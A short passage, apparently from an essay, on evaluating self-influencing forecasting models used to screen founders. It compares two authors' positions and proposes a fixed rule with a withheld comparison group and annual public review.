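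The two positions are closer than the slogan about equilibrium suggests. De Unánue and Sobrino, asking how anyone can evaluate a model that changes its own target, also turn to forecasts that match the outcomes they bring about, combined with continuous monitoring. Heitzig's rule starts from the baseline, so someone has to keep measuring the baseline as markets change. A workable arrangement could apply a fixed rule to every case, forbid officials to override it for particular founders, and keep a small withheld group. A public body could then review the rule each year, using that group to check whether the baseline or the investors' reactions had changed.
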